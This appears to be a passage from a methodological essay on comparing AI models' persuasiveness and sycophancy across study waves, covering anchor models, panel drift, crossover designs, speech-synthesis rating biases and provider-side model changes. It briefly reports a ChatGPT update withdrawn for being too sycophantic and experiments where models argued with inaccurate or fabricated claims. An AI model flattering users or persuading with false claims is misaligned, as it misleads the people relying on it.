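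2.32 × √(2 / 10) ≈ 1.0 point

That is about the same as the standard deviation of 0.98 points between models of similar size in that study. Recruiting more participants would not reduce the variation between issues.

A trend over time has the same weakness. As Hölbling and colleagues added studies in date order, the average moved from a slight human advantage towards parity. They point out that newer studies also used more conversation and personalisation, so the trend may reflect how researchers used the models rather than changes in the models themselves.

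### Could GPT-4o link the published studies?

GPT-4o might serve as an unplanned anchor because it appears in both the 2025 and the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. Both studies recruited UK adults through Prolific, allowed conversations of two to ten turns, and scored opinions as the average of three ratings from 0 to 100.

However, the name GPT-4o covers more than one version of the model. The 2025 study's third experiment tested two dated versions, which differed by 3.50 points. The 2026 article calls its model ChatGPT-4o and gives no date. If it was a third version, a change in its score could come from OpenAI's updates, the panel or both.

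The projects also used different issues, prompts and control groups, as described in the first section. Subtracting the information prompt's average advantage in 2025 to correct for the different prompts could give the wrong adjustment for GPT-4o, perhaps even in the wrong direction, because the prompt's effect varies by model. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks*, the same prompt lowered GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 to 12.7 points while slightly raising those of Claude, Gemini and Grok.

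Participants were also told different things. In 2025, the consent form said that they might talk to an AI model. In 2026, the researchers did not tell them whether their partner was a person or a machine, and it could be either. Conversations lasted an average of 9 minutes in the first project and a median of 14 minutes in the second. The effect of each difference is unknown, so GPT-4o's two scores don't measure how much the panel changed. Its score would also be a good basis for comparison only with models that the researchers tested during the same weeks.

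Open models look more promising, because anyone can keep a copy of their weights. The 2024 scaling study and the 2025 experiments both used six sizes of Qwen1.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. But the researchers trained these models further in each project before using them, so models with the same name may again differ. The 2024 study also showed single messages to Americans, while the 2025 experiments had British participants converse with the models.

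That change of format alone has a large effect. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues found that a single message from GPT-4o moved people by 6.1 points, and a conversation moved them by 2.94 points more. A researcher who compared single messages from 2024 with conversations from 2025 could mistake that difference for progress between model generations. To use the Qwen models as anchors, a group would need to keep the exact copies it had trained and test them again in the original format, on the original issues.

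## Should each participant meet both the old and the new model?

"Testing two models on the same people" can describe two designs. In a one-model-per-person design, researchers recruit one panel and randomly assign each participant to the old model or the new one, as most of the persuasion studies above did. In a within-person design, each participant meets both models.

Both designs keep panel drift out of the comparison. A within-person design needs fewer people, since each supplies two results. It is also the only way to ask people which model they prefer, as Ibrahim and colleagues did with their three chatbots.

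But meeting one model can change how a person responds to the other. A context effect is a change in one model's score caused by the other models tested with it. For example, an old chatbot may seem clumsy only because the participant has also used a better one. Carryover can also distort the comparison, as when the first chatbot's arguments still influence someone talking to the second.

### Benchmarks in speech synthesis

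The longest record of context effects comes from evaluations of text-to-speech systems, which read text aloud. Listeners usually rate short samples from 1 to 5, and researchers call the average the mean opinion score. The Blizzard Challenge, an annual evaluation that began in 2005, gives research teams the same recordings of a speaker, asks each team to build a synthetic voice from them, and plays the results to hundreds of listeners. Each listener generally hears every system, so this is a within-person design.

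In 2008, the organisers added two systems from earlier years as benchmarks. Festival joined fragments of recorded speech, and HTS generated speech from a statistical model. Karaiskos, King and colleagues (2008), in *The Blizzard Challenge 2008*, doubted that the benchmarks could make scores comparable across years, but thought they might make rankings comparable. A team that ranked below Festival in 2007 and above it in 2008 could reasonably believe its system had improved.

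King and Karaiskos (2009) explained in *The Blizzard Challenge 2009* that listeners adjust their use of the five-point scale to the range of samples they hear. Recordings of natural speech can fix the top of the scale, but only the other systems in the test calibrate the rest. When one team asked to withdraw after the 2009 listening test, the organisers kept its results but withheld its name, because all the other scores depended partly on that system.

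Rankings are steadier than scores but contain less information. *Measuring a decade of progress in Text-to-Speech* (King, 2014) states that the Festival benchmark allowed only limited comparisons between years, such as whether a system was better or worse than Festival. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (King, 2025) reports that most entries were much better than the benchmarks by 2013. Beating Festival then no longer distinguished good systems from each other. An old AI model would lose its value as an anchor in the same way if researchers recorded only whether new models beat it.

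### What happened to the old systems' scores

*How do Voices from Past Speech Synthesis Challenges Compare Today?* (Cooper and Yamagishi, 2021) reports a single test of 187 systems, most of them from challenges held between 2008 and 2020. Each of 304 listeners rated one sample from every system. Within each original test, the new scores followed the old ones closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.99, but the scores typically changed by between 0.09 and 0.77 points (root mean square).

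The scores of older systems did not always change more than those of newer ones. The typical change was 0.33 points for systems from the 2008 Blizzard Challenge, 0.76 for those from 2011 and 0.40 for those from 2016, so time alone explains the changes poorly. Differences in the other systems rated alongside them may explain the changes better, but so may differences in the listeners, because the new listeners were native speakers of Japanese rating English speech.

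Even this shared test did not measure progress cleanly. The best Blizzard system from 2016 scored 3.63, while the best from 2013 scored 4.01, probably because the teams had worked from different speakers' recordings. A persuasion study would have the same problem if it tested A on last year's issues and B on new ones, even in the same wave.

Le Maguer, King and Harte (2022), in *Back to the Future*, re-tested the best 2013 system of each older type alongside four modern systems. The old systems scored one point lower than they had in 2013, a quarter of the rating scale's range. They kept their order, but the difference between two of them was no longer statistically significant. Nine years had passed and better systems had joined the test, so this result alone doesn't show whether the passage of time or the new systems lowered the scores.

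Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, deliberately varied which systems were rated together. They ranked the 187 systems by their 2021 scores and re-tested the top 93, 46, 23 and 11 as separate sets. Each of 200 new listeners heard only one set. With the weaker systems removed, some systems lost about a point, and the largest drop in each set ranged from 0.89 to 1.28. The listeners were therefore not rating speech by a fixed standard.

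Scores fell most for systems near the bottom of each set, while some near the top rose by at most 0.15 points. In 2021, nobody had given the lowest rating to any sample from the top 11 systems, but listeners who heard only those systems gave it many times. This tendency to use the whole scale, whatever the quality of the samples, is called range-equalizing bias. The bias was only partial, because listeners to the top 11 still gave high ratings more often than low ones.

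The new listeners were native English speakers, who may have noticed flaws that the Japanese listeners missed. Comparing the new tests with each other avoids this problem. One system from 2011 was the worst synthetic voice in both of the smallest sets. Its score fell by 0.89 points in the set of 23 systems and by 1.28 in the set of 11. The extra 0.39 points probably came from being rated alongside stronger systems, but that figure is rough because only 48 and 24 people listened to the two sets.

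The 2023 tests also make the high correlations from 2021 less reassuring. Those correlations were high partly because each challenge included both very good and very bad systems. When the top 11 were tested only against each other, the correlation between their new and old scores was just 0.42. The pairs that changed order were ones that the 2021 test had not clearly separated. Successive AI models may often be this close, so a high correlation across many models is weak evidence that A and B would keep their order.

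Repeating an old test with its original systems shows the effect of time and new listeners. Adding or removing systems then shows how a system's score depends on the others in the test. *The Limits of the Mean Opinion Score for Speech Synthesis Evaluation*, by the team behind the 2022 re-test, does both in four experiments that replicate and extend the 2013 challenge. *New Research Reassesses the Evaluation of Speech Synthesis Technology* (2023), a summary from ADAPT, the research centre where two of the team work, reports that the presence of either weaker or stronger systems affected scores.

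A system's published scores can also fall over time without anyone planning a re-test. The speech system Tacotron 2 scored 4.53 in 2018, 4.20 in a 2020 study and 3.01 in a 2022 study. Cooper and Yamagishi stress that these studies differed in many ways, but the fall is what we would expect if researchers kept comparing the system with better rivals. King argues that a mean opinion score compared with one from another test "is misleading and should be ignored".

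Context effects may be smaller in studies of chatbots. Speech listeners rate dozens of short samples in quick succession, whereas a panel member might have two ten-minute conversations. On Chatbot Arena, Chen and colleagues found no sign that a strong model in one comparison made the next verdict harsher. Persuasion scores may be even less affected, because participants rate their agreement with a policy, not the quality of the chatbot. This reason doesn't apply to sycophancy ratings, because participants judge the chatbot itself.

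### When a context effect looks like panel drift

Suppose that last year participants met only model A and gave it an average sycophancy rating of 3.4 out of 5. This year, each participant meets A and a more sycophantic model, B. A's rating falls to 2.6, and B gets 3.8. The researchers would conclude that the panel now sees 0.8 points less sycophancy in the same behaviour.

They could check this by recruiting two extra groups this year, one that meets only A and one that meets only B.

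| | A's rating | B's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Last year, alone | 3.4 | not tested |
| This year, together | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| This year, alone | 3.2 | 3.5 |

The change in A's rating now splits into two parts:

2.6 − 3.4 = (2.6 − 3.2) + (3.2 − 3.4)

−0.8 = −0.6 − 0.2

Only 0.2 points of the fall are panel drift. The other 0.6 are a context effect, because A looks restrained beside B. Without the extra groups, the researchers would have added all 0.8 points to B's rating and estimated that last year's panel would have given it 4.6. People who met only B rated it 3.5, and adding the 0.2 points of panel drift gives an estimate of 3.7.

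The gap between the models is also larger when each participant meets both (1.2 points) than when each meets only one (0.3 points). The smaller gap better describes how someone who uses a single chatbot would see the difference between the models, while the larger one is more relevant to someone choosing between two. Researchers should decide which of these situations they want to study before they choose a design.

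This error can also occur in the opposite direction. If last year's participants had met A beside a more sycophantic model and this year's met only A, A's rating could rise even though neither A nor the panel had changed.

### Why the same issue does not work twice

In a persuasion study, carryover is a more serious problem than context. Suppose A moves a participant from 50 to 57 on a housing policy, and the participant then discusses the same policy with B. B would have moved a fresh participant by 9 points, but this one has already heard many of B's arguments and moves only 4 more, to 61. An estimate of B's effect would be much too low if measured from 57 (4 points) and would include A's effect if measured from 50 (11 points).

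Adjusting for the opinion a participant held just before the second conversation doesn't solve this. A participant whose opinion A has just moved to 57 differs from one who has always been at 57, because only the first has heard A's arguments and responded to them.

A break between sessions is a poor remedy because Hackenburg and colleagues found that part of the effect can last for months, and many participants would drop out during a wait that long.

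Researchers therefore have to give the second model a different issue. It should also be unrelated to the first, since a conversation about income tax could change what someone thinks about public spending. Other kinds of carryover remain. A participant may be tired when the second conversation starts, or may distrust the second chatbot because the first got a fact wrong.

### A crossover with two models and two issues

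In a crossover design, each participant meets both models and researchers vary the order. With two issues, the design needs four groups so that each model argues each issue equally often in the first and second conversations. Participants rate both issues before any conversation can affect their answers. A control group has two neutral conversations.

Suppose A's average effect is 7 points and B's is 9, as in the puzzle. Suppose also that, for every participant, each model's effect is 1 point above its average on housing and 1 point below it on transport, and that tiredness lowers the effect of any second conversation by 2 points.

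| Group | First conversation | Second conversation | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A on housing: 8 | B on transport: 6 | −2 |
| 2 | B on housing: 10 | A on transport: 4 | 6 |
| 3 | A on transport: 6 | B on housing: 8 | 2 |
| 4 | B on transport: 8 | A on housing: 6 | 2 |

The groups disagree widely, and group 1 alone would suggest that A is more persuasive. But with groups of equal size, the differences between issues and positions cancel out:

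(−2 + 6 + 2 + 2) / 4 = 2

A crossover can need far fewer participants. If a one-model-per-person study would need 2,000 people, then by the formula for returning participants given earlier, a crossover reaches the same precision with 1,000 people if each person's two results are unrelated, 800 if their correlation is 0.2, and 500 if it is 0.5. Studies of chatbot ratings probably gain most, because a harsh rater tends to rate both models harshly. In persuasion studies, how far someone's view shifts on housing may be only weakly related to how far it shifts on transport, so most of the saving comes from holding two conversations with each person.

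Equal carryover also cancels out, but unequal carryover does not. Suppose that B is so insistent that people become wary, and whichever model they meet next loses another 2 points, while A has no such effect. A's scores in the second conversation fall from 4 to 2 in group 2 and from 6 to 4 in group 4. The estimated gap becomes:

(−2 + 8 + 2 + 4) / 4 = 3

The error of 1 point is half the difference between the two models' carryover. It would not shrink with more participants.

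The researchers could look for unequal carryover by comparing the gap between the models in first conversations with the gap in second ones. Here, B leads by 2 points in the first and by 4 in the second. But this check is far less precise than the main result. With 1,000 people, a standard deviation of 15 points after adjusting for starting opinions, and a correlation of 0.2, the standard error is 0.6 for the estimated gap between the models and 1.5 for the difference between the two gaps, so the researchers would usually miss a difference of 2. Even if they found it, the cause might be that practice changes how the models compare, rather than that B left people wary.

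A balanced order can't remove context effects either, because every participant still meets both models. The Blizzard Challenge orders its systems with Latin squares, in which each system appears once in every position, but its scores still depend on which systems are in the test.

### Which remedy fits which study

For persuasion, giving each participant one model is usually the best choice. It prevents both carryover and context effects within the study, and the only trade-off is a larger sample. But it can't control which chatbots participants use at home, so the effects of that use remain part of panel drift.

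A group that can't recruit enough people could run a crossover and use the second conversations only as supporting evidence. The first conversations work as a one-model-per-person study if participants give their ratings before they see the second model or learn that there will be one. In the crossover above, with 1,000 people, first conversations alone would estimate the gap with a standard error of 0.95 instead of 0.6. The researchers should choose the main analysis in advance. If they used all the conversations unless the check found carryover, they would usually miss real carryover and keep the biased estimate.

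Some studies need people to judge several models, perhaps because untrained participants find it hard to rate one chatbot on its own. In these studies, each participant can rate the same two models, C and D, along with either A or B, so that A and B are judged against the same alternatives. C and D have to stay the same in later waves too.

Audio quality tests use a related method called MUSHRA, in which listeners rate several samples together, including a hidden high-quality reference and one or more fixed anchors. ADAPT reports that Le Maguer, King and Harte suggest relying on more robust methods such as MUSHRA until better ones exist. But fixing only some of the samples isn't enough to keep scores stable. In experiments that Cooper and Yamagishi review, MUSHRA scores changed with the mix of good and bad samples even when the anchors stayed constant.

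The method also limits how many systems researchers can compare. *MUSHRA–1S* (2025) reports that the international standard recommends at most 12 samples at a time and ideally 7, while online listeners do best with 5 or 6. It therefore considers standard MUSHRA impractical for tracking performance over long periods. Conversations take much longer than speech samples, so each person in a chatbot study might manage only three or four models. A fixed set will also become outdated, and replacing it requires the same overlap between old and new as replacing an anchor.

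If a study has to show people both A and B, an extra group that meets only A can still separate drift from context, as in the sycophancy example. Strictly, this group should repeat what last year's participants did, so if they met A alongside C, it should too. It also has to be as large as a full arm to measure the drift as precisely as before. Other participants should meet only B, since B may be next year's anchor and will need a starting score unaffected by comparison with A.

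## What if the panel changes towards one model more than another?

In the puzzle, the research group estimated that B would have scored 12 on last year's panel. It assumed that B would have lost the same 3 points between the waves as A did. Suppose that B would in fact have lost only 1. It would then have scored 9 + 1 = 10 last year, and the estimate is 2 points too high:

error = B's drift − A's drift = −1 − (−3) = 2

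An error of this size could change a decision. The developer who planned to add safeguards to any model scoring above 11 would add them at 12 but not at 10. B would also have only equalled A last year, although the error does not affect its 2-point lead today.

### Old models run out of facts

Outdated information may weaken an old model's arguments about current issues, even if the model is unchanged and people are as open to persuasion as before. *Are LLMs Prescient?* (Dai, Teehan and Ren, 2024) tested unchanged models on questions generated from daily news between 2020 and 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly answered 81% of the true-or-false questions from 2020, but only 64% of those from 2024.

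The models' accuracy also declined at different rates. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4's accuracy fell by an average of 4.2% a year before its training cutoff and 18.5% a year after it. GPT-3.5's fell by only 0.3% a year after its cutoff. Recent news articles often improved accuracy, but it still declined over time. These questions asked models to predict the day's news, which is harder than arguing about a policy, so persuasiveness may decline more slowly.

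Facts seem to matter for persuasion. *Just the facts* tested eight versions of a conversation in which GPT-4 tried to talk people out of conspiracy beliefs, and only the version without counterevidence had no effect. PsyPost reported that chatbots in a study led by Lin lost more than half their persuasive power when researchers stopped them from using facts and evidence. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the number of checkable claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effects between conditions, and 75% among models that had only their developers' own training.

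But an outdated claim can still persuade someone who doesn't know it is outdated. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones (R² of 0.89 versus 0.75). Participants who heard a larger share of inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up. In the 2025 experiments, telling a model to use fabricated information did not make it significantly more or less persuasive.

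An old model is therefore most likely to weaken on issues it has little to say about, or on which participants know that the facts have changed. The group can check for the first problem by counting the claims in A's conversations in both waves. In 2025, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, so a fall from 30 claims to 20 might reduce A's effect by 3 points. This estimate is rough because it comes from comparing different persuasion strategies, not the same model at different dates.

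### People may learn one model's style

Some people become very good at recognising AI-written text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025), five people who often used language models for writing detected 92.7% of articles by GPT-4o. Four people without that experience detected 56.7% and wrongly labelled about half of the human articles as AI.

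Part of this skill can be specific to one model. One of the five experts detected 97% of GPT-4o's articles but 80% of Claude's. Another detected 87% of GPT-4o's but 17% of those from o1-pro, an OpenAI model that had just come out. The other three detected at least 90% of the articles from each model. Five people are too few to show how common this is, but a panel could plausibly learn to recognise A and still be unfamiliar with B.

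Taking part in a study probably doesn't teach people to detect AI text unless someone tells them when they are right. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) asked 254 Czech speakers which of two texts a person had written. Those who learned the answer after each pair were right 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for the rest, who did not improve with practice. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) cites earlier work in which more exposure to mixed human and AI content online did not improve detection either. Using a chatbot at home may teach people more, because they know that everything it writes comes from AI.

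But recognising AI may not make people harder to persuade. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes an experiment with 955 people in which a model was about equally persuasive whether the researchers presented it as an AI tool or as a human expert. A bad reputation could matter more. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found ChatGPT less persuasive about economic misconceptions when people perceived it as politically biased. If news reports accused A of bias between the waves, A could lose points that B would not.

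### Stronger models run out of room

Differences between persuaders shrink when people already agree with them. In the 2026 experiments, AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 points among those at the 75th. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest this may be partly because people who already agree have less room to move.

Suppose a typical participant last year started at 80 on the 100-point scale, and A moved people by 10 points while B would have moved them by 12. This year, the typical participant starts at 92, so neither model can move them by more than 8 points. If both models reach that limit, A's score has fallen by 2 points and B's by 4. The group would add A's 2-point loss to B's score of 8 and estimate that B would have scored 10 last year, instead of 12. The ceiling therefore makes B look too weak on last year's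 panel, which is the opposite of the error caused by outdated facts in A.

To avoid this problem, Hackenburg and colleagues chose issues with moderate public support for their first experiment in 2025. But support can change later. If support for an issue moves close to 0 or 100 before wave 2, the group can leave that issue out of the comparison in both waves.

### Drift that is parallel on one scale but not on another

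The choice of scale also matters, as when B's estimated score was 12 in points but 12.9 in proportions. Percentages raise the same problem, and researchers often analyse them in log-odds, a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%:

log-odds = ln[p / (1 − p)]

Suppose that the group measures sycophancy by the share of participants who say that a chatbot flattered them, and that A's share rises from 20% last year to 30% this year. The change in log-odds is:

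ln(0.3 / 0.7) − ln(0.2 / 0.8) ≈ 0.54

The same change in log-odds would take a model from 60% to 72%, while the same change in percentage points would take it to 70%. So if B scores 72% this year, its estimated score on last year's panel is 60% assuming parallel drift in log-odds, or 62% assuming parallel drift in percentage points.

Economists face this choice when they use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group affected by a policy with the change in an unaffected group. The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the policy. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022), a review of the method, warns that it is often not obvious why trends should be parallel on the scale a researcher has chosen.

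Roth and Sant'Anna (2020) proved in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* that only under restrictive conditions are trends parallel on every scale that keeps individual outcomes in the same order. For AI models A and B, this would happen if people's responses to both had the same distribution in each wave, or if responses to neither model changed. It could also happen if some panelists changed over time but responded alike to both models, while the rest responded differently to the two models but never changed. Randomly assigning participants doesn't meet the first condition, because similar groups of people can still respond differently to different models.

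Roth and Sant'Anna also propose a test that works with a single anchor. Suppose that 10% of participants gave A the top rating for sycophancy last year and 30% do so this year, while 15% give it to B. Subtracting A's 20-point rise from B's 15% implies that −5% of last year's panel would have given B the top rating, which is impossible, so drift can't be parallel on every scale. When Roth and Sant'Anna applied the test to US wages, the data for 2007 to 2015 failed but the data for 2010 to 2015 did not. A study that passes may still have drift that isn't parallel on the scale it uses.

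A second old model could in principle show which scale fits better. If it scored 60% last year, a rise to 70% would favour percentage points and a rise to 72% would favour log-odds. But a study would need about 16,000 people per arm in each wave to have an 80% chance of distinguishing the two. Most groups will have to choose a scale in advance, explain why, and show how much the result changes on another scale.

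### What one, two and many anchors can reveal

With one anchor, the group learns how much A's score changed but usually can't check whether another model's score would have changed equally. A second old model, E, provides a comparison. Suppose A loses 3 points and E loses 1. The drift isn't the same for both models, but the group doesn't know which one is unusual. The panel may have become 1 point harder to persuade while A lost 2 more because of something specific to A, or it may have become 3 points harder while E gained 2. *Anchor Point Selection* describes a similar problem in testing, where the scale has no natural zero and the choice of anchor questions is critical to finding the questions that work differently for two groups of test-takers.

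More anchors make an unusual one easier to find. In exam research, item parameter drift is a change over time in a property of a question, such as its difficulty. *Investigating the Impact of Item Parameter Drift for Item Response Theory Models* gives curriculum changes as one possible cause. *How to Investigate the Effects of Groups on Changes* explains the all-other anchor method, which researchers can use to find affected questions by testing each one on the assumption that all the others are stable.

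The group could do the same with five old models, comparing each one's drift with the average of the other four.

| Old model | Drift | Average of the other four | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |
| E | −1.0 | −1.5 | +0.5 |
| F | −1.0 | −1.5 | +0.5 |
| G | −0.5 | −1.6 | +1.1 |
| H | −1.5 | −1.4 | −0.1 |

With 1,000 new people per arm in each wave and a standard deviation of 15 points after adjusting for starting opinions, each difference has a standard error of about 0.75. A's difference is 2.7 times its standard error, just above the 2.6 needed at the 5% level when testing five models. Without the adjustment, the standard error would be 1.25, and A's result could easily be due to chance.

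An unusual anchor also distorts the results for the other anchors. G seems to have drifted 1.1 points less than the rest, but the gap shrinks to 0.7 points without A. The group should therefore set aside the most unusual model and recalculate. It should choose the rule for excluding models before seeing the data, so that it can't keep only the anchors that give the answer it prefers.

Testing organisations handle drifted questions in several ways. *Overview and current management of computerized adaptive testing in licensing/certification examinations* describes averaging the two difficulty estimates for a question that changes moderately in the same direction twice in a row, and immediately removing a question that changes by a large amount. *Adjusting for cross-cultural differences in computer-adaptive tests of quality of life* instead keeps such questions but lets their difficulty vary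 between countries, and uses the stable questions to link the scales.

That second approach suits the persuasion study, because the group still needs A to measure today's gap of 2 points but can estimate the panel's drift from E, F, G and H alone. Their average drift is −1, which puts B at 10 on last year's panel.

However, B may be more like A than like the other four. If A and B come from the same developer and people have tired of that developer's style, B would have lost about as much as A, and 12 would be the better estimate. The group should choose anchors of different ages, developers and strengths, and look for a pattern in their drift. If the oldest models lost the most, that would suggest their facts are outdated, while larger losses among the most persuasive models would suggest a ceiling. Five models are too few to separate these explanations reliably, especially if the oldest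 are also the weakest.

Re-testing more old models cannot reveal a problem that affects all of them but not B. If missing facts had lowered every anchor's score by 2 points, the anchors would all show the same drift and still give the wrong correction for B. Correcting each model with votes on other models' pairs worked well on Chatbot Arena, but that result has the same limitation because all of those models were already on the site. Researchers can compare A's drift directly with B's only in wave 3, when both have scores from two waves. Even then, equal drift from wave 2 to wave 3 would not prove that drift was equal from wave 1 to wave 2.

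### How many anchors are worth running?

Exam researchers disagree about how many questions to use. *Linking of Rasch-Scaled Tests* argues that the number should depend on how well the questions fit the statistical model, not on the usual rule of using 20% of the test. *The stability of IRT parameters under several test equating conditions* cites a recommendation to use up to five stable questions that separate strong students from weak ones well. It also cites research showing that adding more questions helps less and less.

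The gains also diminish for AI models. Suppose that drift varies between models with a standard deviation of 1 point, close to the spread in the table, and that the group has 4,000 conversations per wave to divide among its anchors. Leaving out the control group, the typical error in predicting B's drift from k anchors is:

√(1 + 1 / k + 2 × 15² / 4,000)

The first term is B's own departure from the average model, the second is the anchors' departure from it, and the third is sampling error. The result is 1.45 points with one anchor, 1.17 with four and 1.08 with twenty. Four anchors provide most of the benefit, and even an unlimited number would leave an error of at least 1 point, because adding anchors doesn't reduce B's own departure. Dividing the conversations also leaves fewer for A, which makes the estimate of today's gap between A and B less precise.

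### Choosing issues that do not go out of date

The group can reduce the problem of outdated facts by including issues on which the evidence changes slowly, such as whether voting should be compulsory. Suppose half of its issues are like this and the other half depend on recent events. A's score falls by 1 point on the slow-changing issues and 5 on the topical ones, an average of 3. If B scores 9 on the slow-changing issues, adding back the point A lost gives B an estimated score of 10 on them last year.

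The difference between the two kinds of issue could mean that A lacked facts, but recent events may also have made people's opinions on topical issues firmer, which would affect B as well. The group could test this by giving A a short briefing of current facts before some of its wave 2 conversations. If the briefed version regains most of the lost points, missing facts are the likely cause. The briefing changes the system, though, so the group still has to run A without it to measure drift.

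Using only settled issues would hide a real advantage of B, since people also talk to chatbots about current events. The group can use both settled and current issues for today's comparison, and only settled ones for the link with last year. It should start with more issues than it needs, because an issue that looks settled in wave 1 may be in the news by wave 2.

### Showing how far the conclusion depends on parallel drift

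The group can't remove all doubt about B's drift, but it can show what each possible value would imply.

| If B would have changed by | B's score last year | B minus A last year | B minus A today |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 13 | 3 | 2 |
| −3 | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| −2 | 11 | 1 | 2 |
| −1 | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| 0 | 9 | −1 | 2 |

B would have passed the developer's limit of 11 only if it had lost more than 2 points, and would have beaten A last year only if it had lost more than 1. Readers can judge whether losses that large are plausible.

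The group also needs to justify the range it reports. The five old models' scores fell by 0.5 to 3 points, which puts B between 9.5 and 12 on last year's panel. Adding a 95% margin for sampling error of about 1.9 points at each end widens the range to 7.6 to 13.9. This range is cautious because some of the spread among the old models is sampling error, but B could still fall outside it because B is newer than all of them. On these figures, the group can't tell whether B would have passed the limit of 11 on last year's panel.

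## What if the old model is still available but no longer served the same way?

All the drift estimates so far assume that A is the same system in both waves. But a provider can keep a model available under the same name, with the same weights, and still change the answers that participants see. In the puzzle, suppose that such a change makes A 2 points less persuasive, so that it scores 5 in wave 2 instead of 7. Then:

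9 − 10 = (9 − 5) + (5 − 10)

−1 = 4 − 5

The research group would report a gain of 4 points from the new model and a panel drift of −5, when the true figures are 2 and −3. The total is −1 either way because it depends only on A's score in wave 1 and B's in wave 2, so it can't reveal an error in A's wave 2 score.

The gap of 4 is correct for A as the provider now serves it but wrong for the A that the group tested last year. Using that gap also raises B's estimated score on last year's panel from 12 to 14.

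A change that affects both models causes a different problem. Suppose the provider adds a safety filter to all its models, and the filter lowers the scores of A and B by 2 points each.

| | A in wave 2 | B in wave 2 | B minus A | Measured drift | B's estimated score last year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 7 | 9 | 2 | −3 | 12 |
| Only A altered | 5 | 9 | 4 | −5 | 14 |
| Both altered | 5 | 7 | 2 | −5 | 12 |

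If the filter is on both models, the gap is correct and only the drift is wrong. The estimate of 12 is also correct for B without the filter. Testing two models from the same provider therefore gives a group some protection against changes to the provider's whole service, but none against changes to only one model.

### What a dated version fixes

Requesting a snapshot keeps the model's weights fixed, but the group has to know which names are snapshots. On OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* page, the short name gpt-5.5 defaults to a snapshot dated 23 April 2026, and researchers who want consistent behaviour should request the dated version. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias but claude-sonnet-4-6 is a snapshot, because the company dropped dates from its names with the 4.6 generation. Google says only that its stable Gemini models "usually don't change", and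 it gives two weeks' notice by email before it switches the version behind a "latest" alias.

Even a fixed model reaches participants through other software. Anthropic says the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change while the model ID and weights stay the same, and warns of occasional "minor differences in observable behavior". These differences may not be minor for persuasion. If a new classifier made A refuse to argue in two of every seven conversations, and refusals persuaded nobody, A's score would fall from 7 to 5.

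| What can change | Does a snapshot fix it? | What the group can do |
|---|---|---|
| Version behind an alias | Yes | Request the snapshot by name |
| System prompt | Not in a consumer product | Use the programming interface (API) and supply its own |
| Temperature and reasoning effort | Not if the group relies on defaults | Set them in every request, where the model allows it |
| Answer limits | Not reliably | Set a limit and record cut-off answers |
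| Web search | No, because search results change | Leave it off, or save what the model retrieved |
| Safety filters | No | Record refusals and interrupted answers |
| Routing between models | Not in a consumer product | Use the API and record which model answered |
| Numerical precision | Not necessarily | Test the answers, or host the model |

Numerical precision is the least visible of these changes. Providers can cut costs by quantizing a model, which means storing its weights with fewer digits. This slightly changes the model's choice of words, even though its name stays the same.

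Default settings can also distort the comparison within a single wave. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that reasoning effort defaulted to medium in GPT-5, to none in GPT-5.1 and to medium again in GPT-5.5. A group that ran GPT-5 beside GPT-5.1 without setting the effort would have compared a model that reasoned before answering with one that didn't. Setting the same effort for both is better, but OpenAI warns that thinking time is not directly comparable between models.

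### Changes that providers and researchers have recorded

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known early study of such changes, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT. The researchers asked each version to reason step by step about whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. Between March and June, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

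Part of GPT-4's fall in accuracy came from a change in how it followed the prompt rather than a loss of mathematical ability. Without the instruction to reason, its accuracy was 59.6% in March and 51.0% in June, so most of the March version's advantage depended on an instruction that the June version did not follow. The June version also called almost every number composite, which yields about 50% accuracy on a test in which half the numbers are prime.

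Both versions were dated snapshots, so the study shows what could happen to someone who used an alias as OpenAI moved it from one version to the next, not that a snapshot itself changed. Using one updated model to correct results from another is also risky, because GPT-3.5 improved on the same questions that GPT-4 got worse at. A further change might have shown up in a persuasion study, since GPT-4 became less willing to answer opinion questions.

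According to OpenAI's records, the company updated chat-latest, an alias that points to a model used in ChatGPT, four times between late May and early October 2026. Hackenburg and colleagues compared two versions of GPT-4o and found the newer one, released on 27 March 2025, more persuasive. That version was also first available in the API through an alias, chatgpt-4o-latest, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. OpenAI planned to release a dated version later.

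A month after that release, on 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT. By 29 April it had reversed the update because the model was too sycophantic. A study of ChatGPT's sycophancy during those few days would have recorded a sharp rise even though the model's name had not changed, and the same study a week later might have found no rise.

Providers can change a setting without meaning to. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on answers in ChatGPT at two settings, and accidentally did the same at a third, called Extended. It restored the Extended setting on 4 February. A participant who chose Extended during those 25 days got less reasoning than one who chose it in December.

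Other changes affect the experience of talking to the model without changing its text. In February 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster in the API and said the weights were unchanged. Speed may affect persuasion, since AI was less persuasive in the 2026 experiments when it had to write at human length and speed, but nobody knows how much speed alone matters. Researchers can avoid differences in speed by showing every answer at the same fixed pace.

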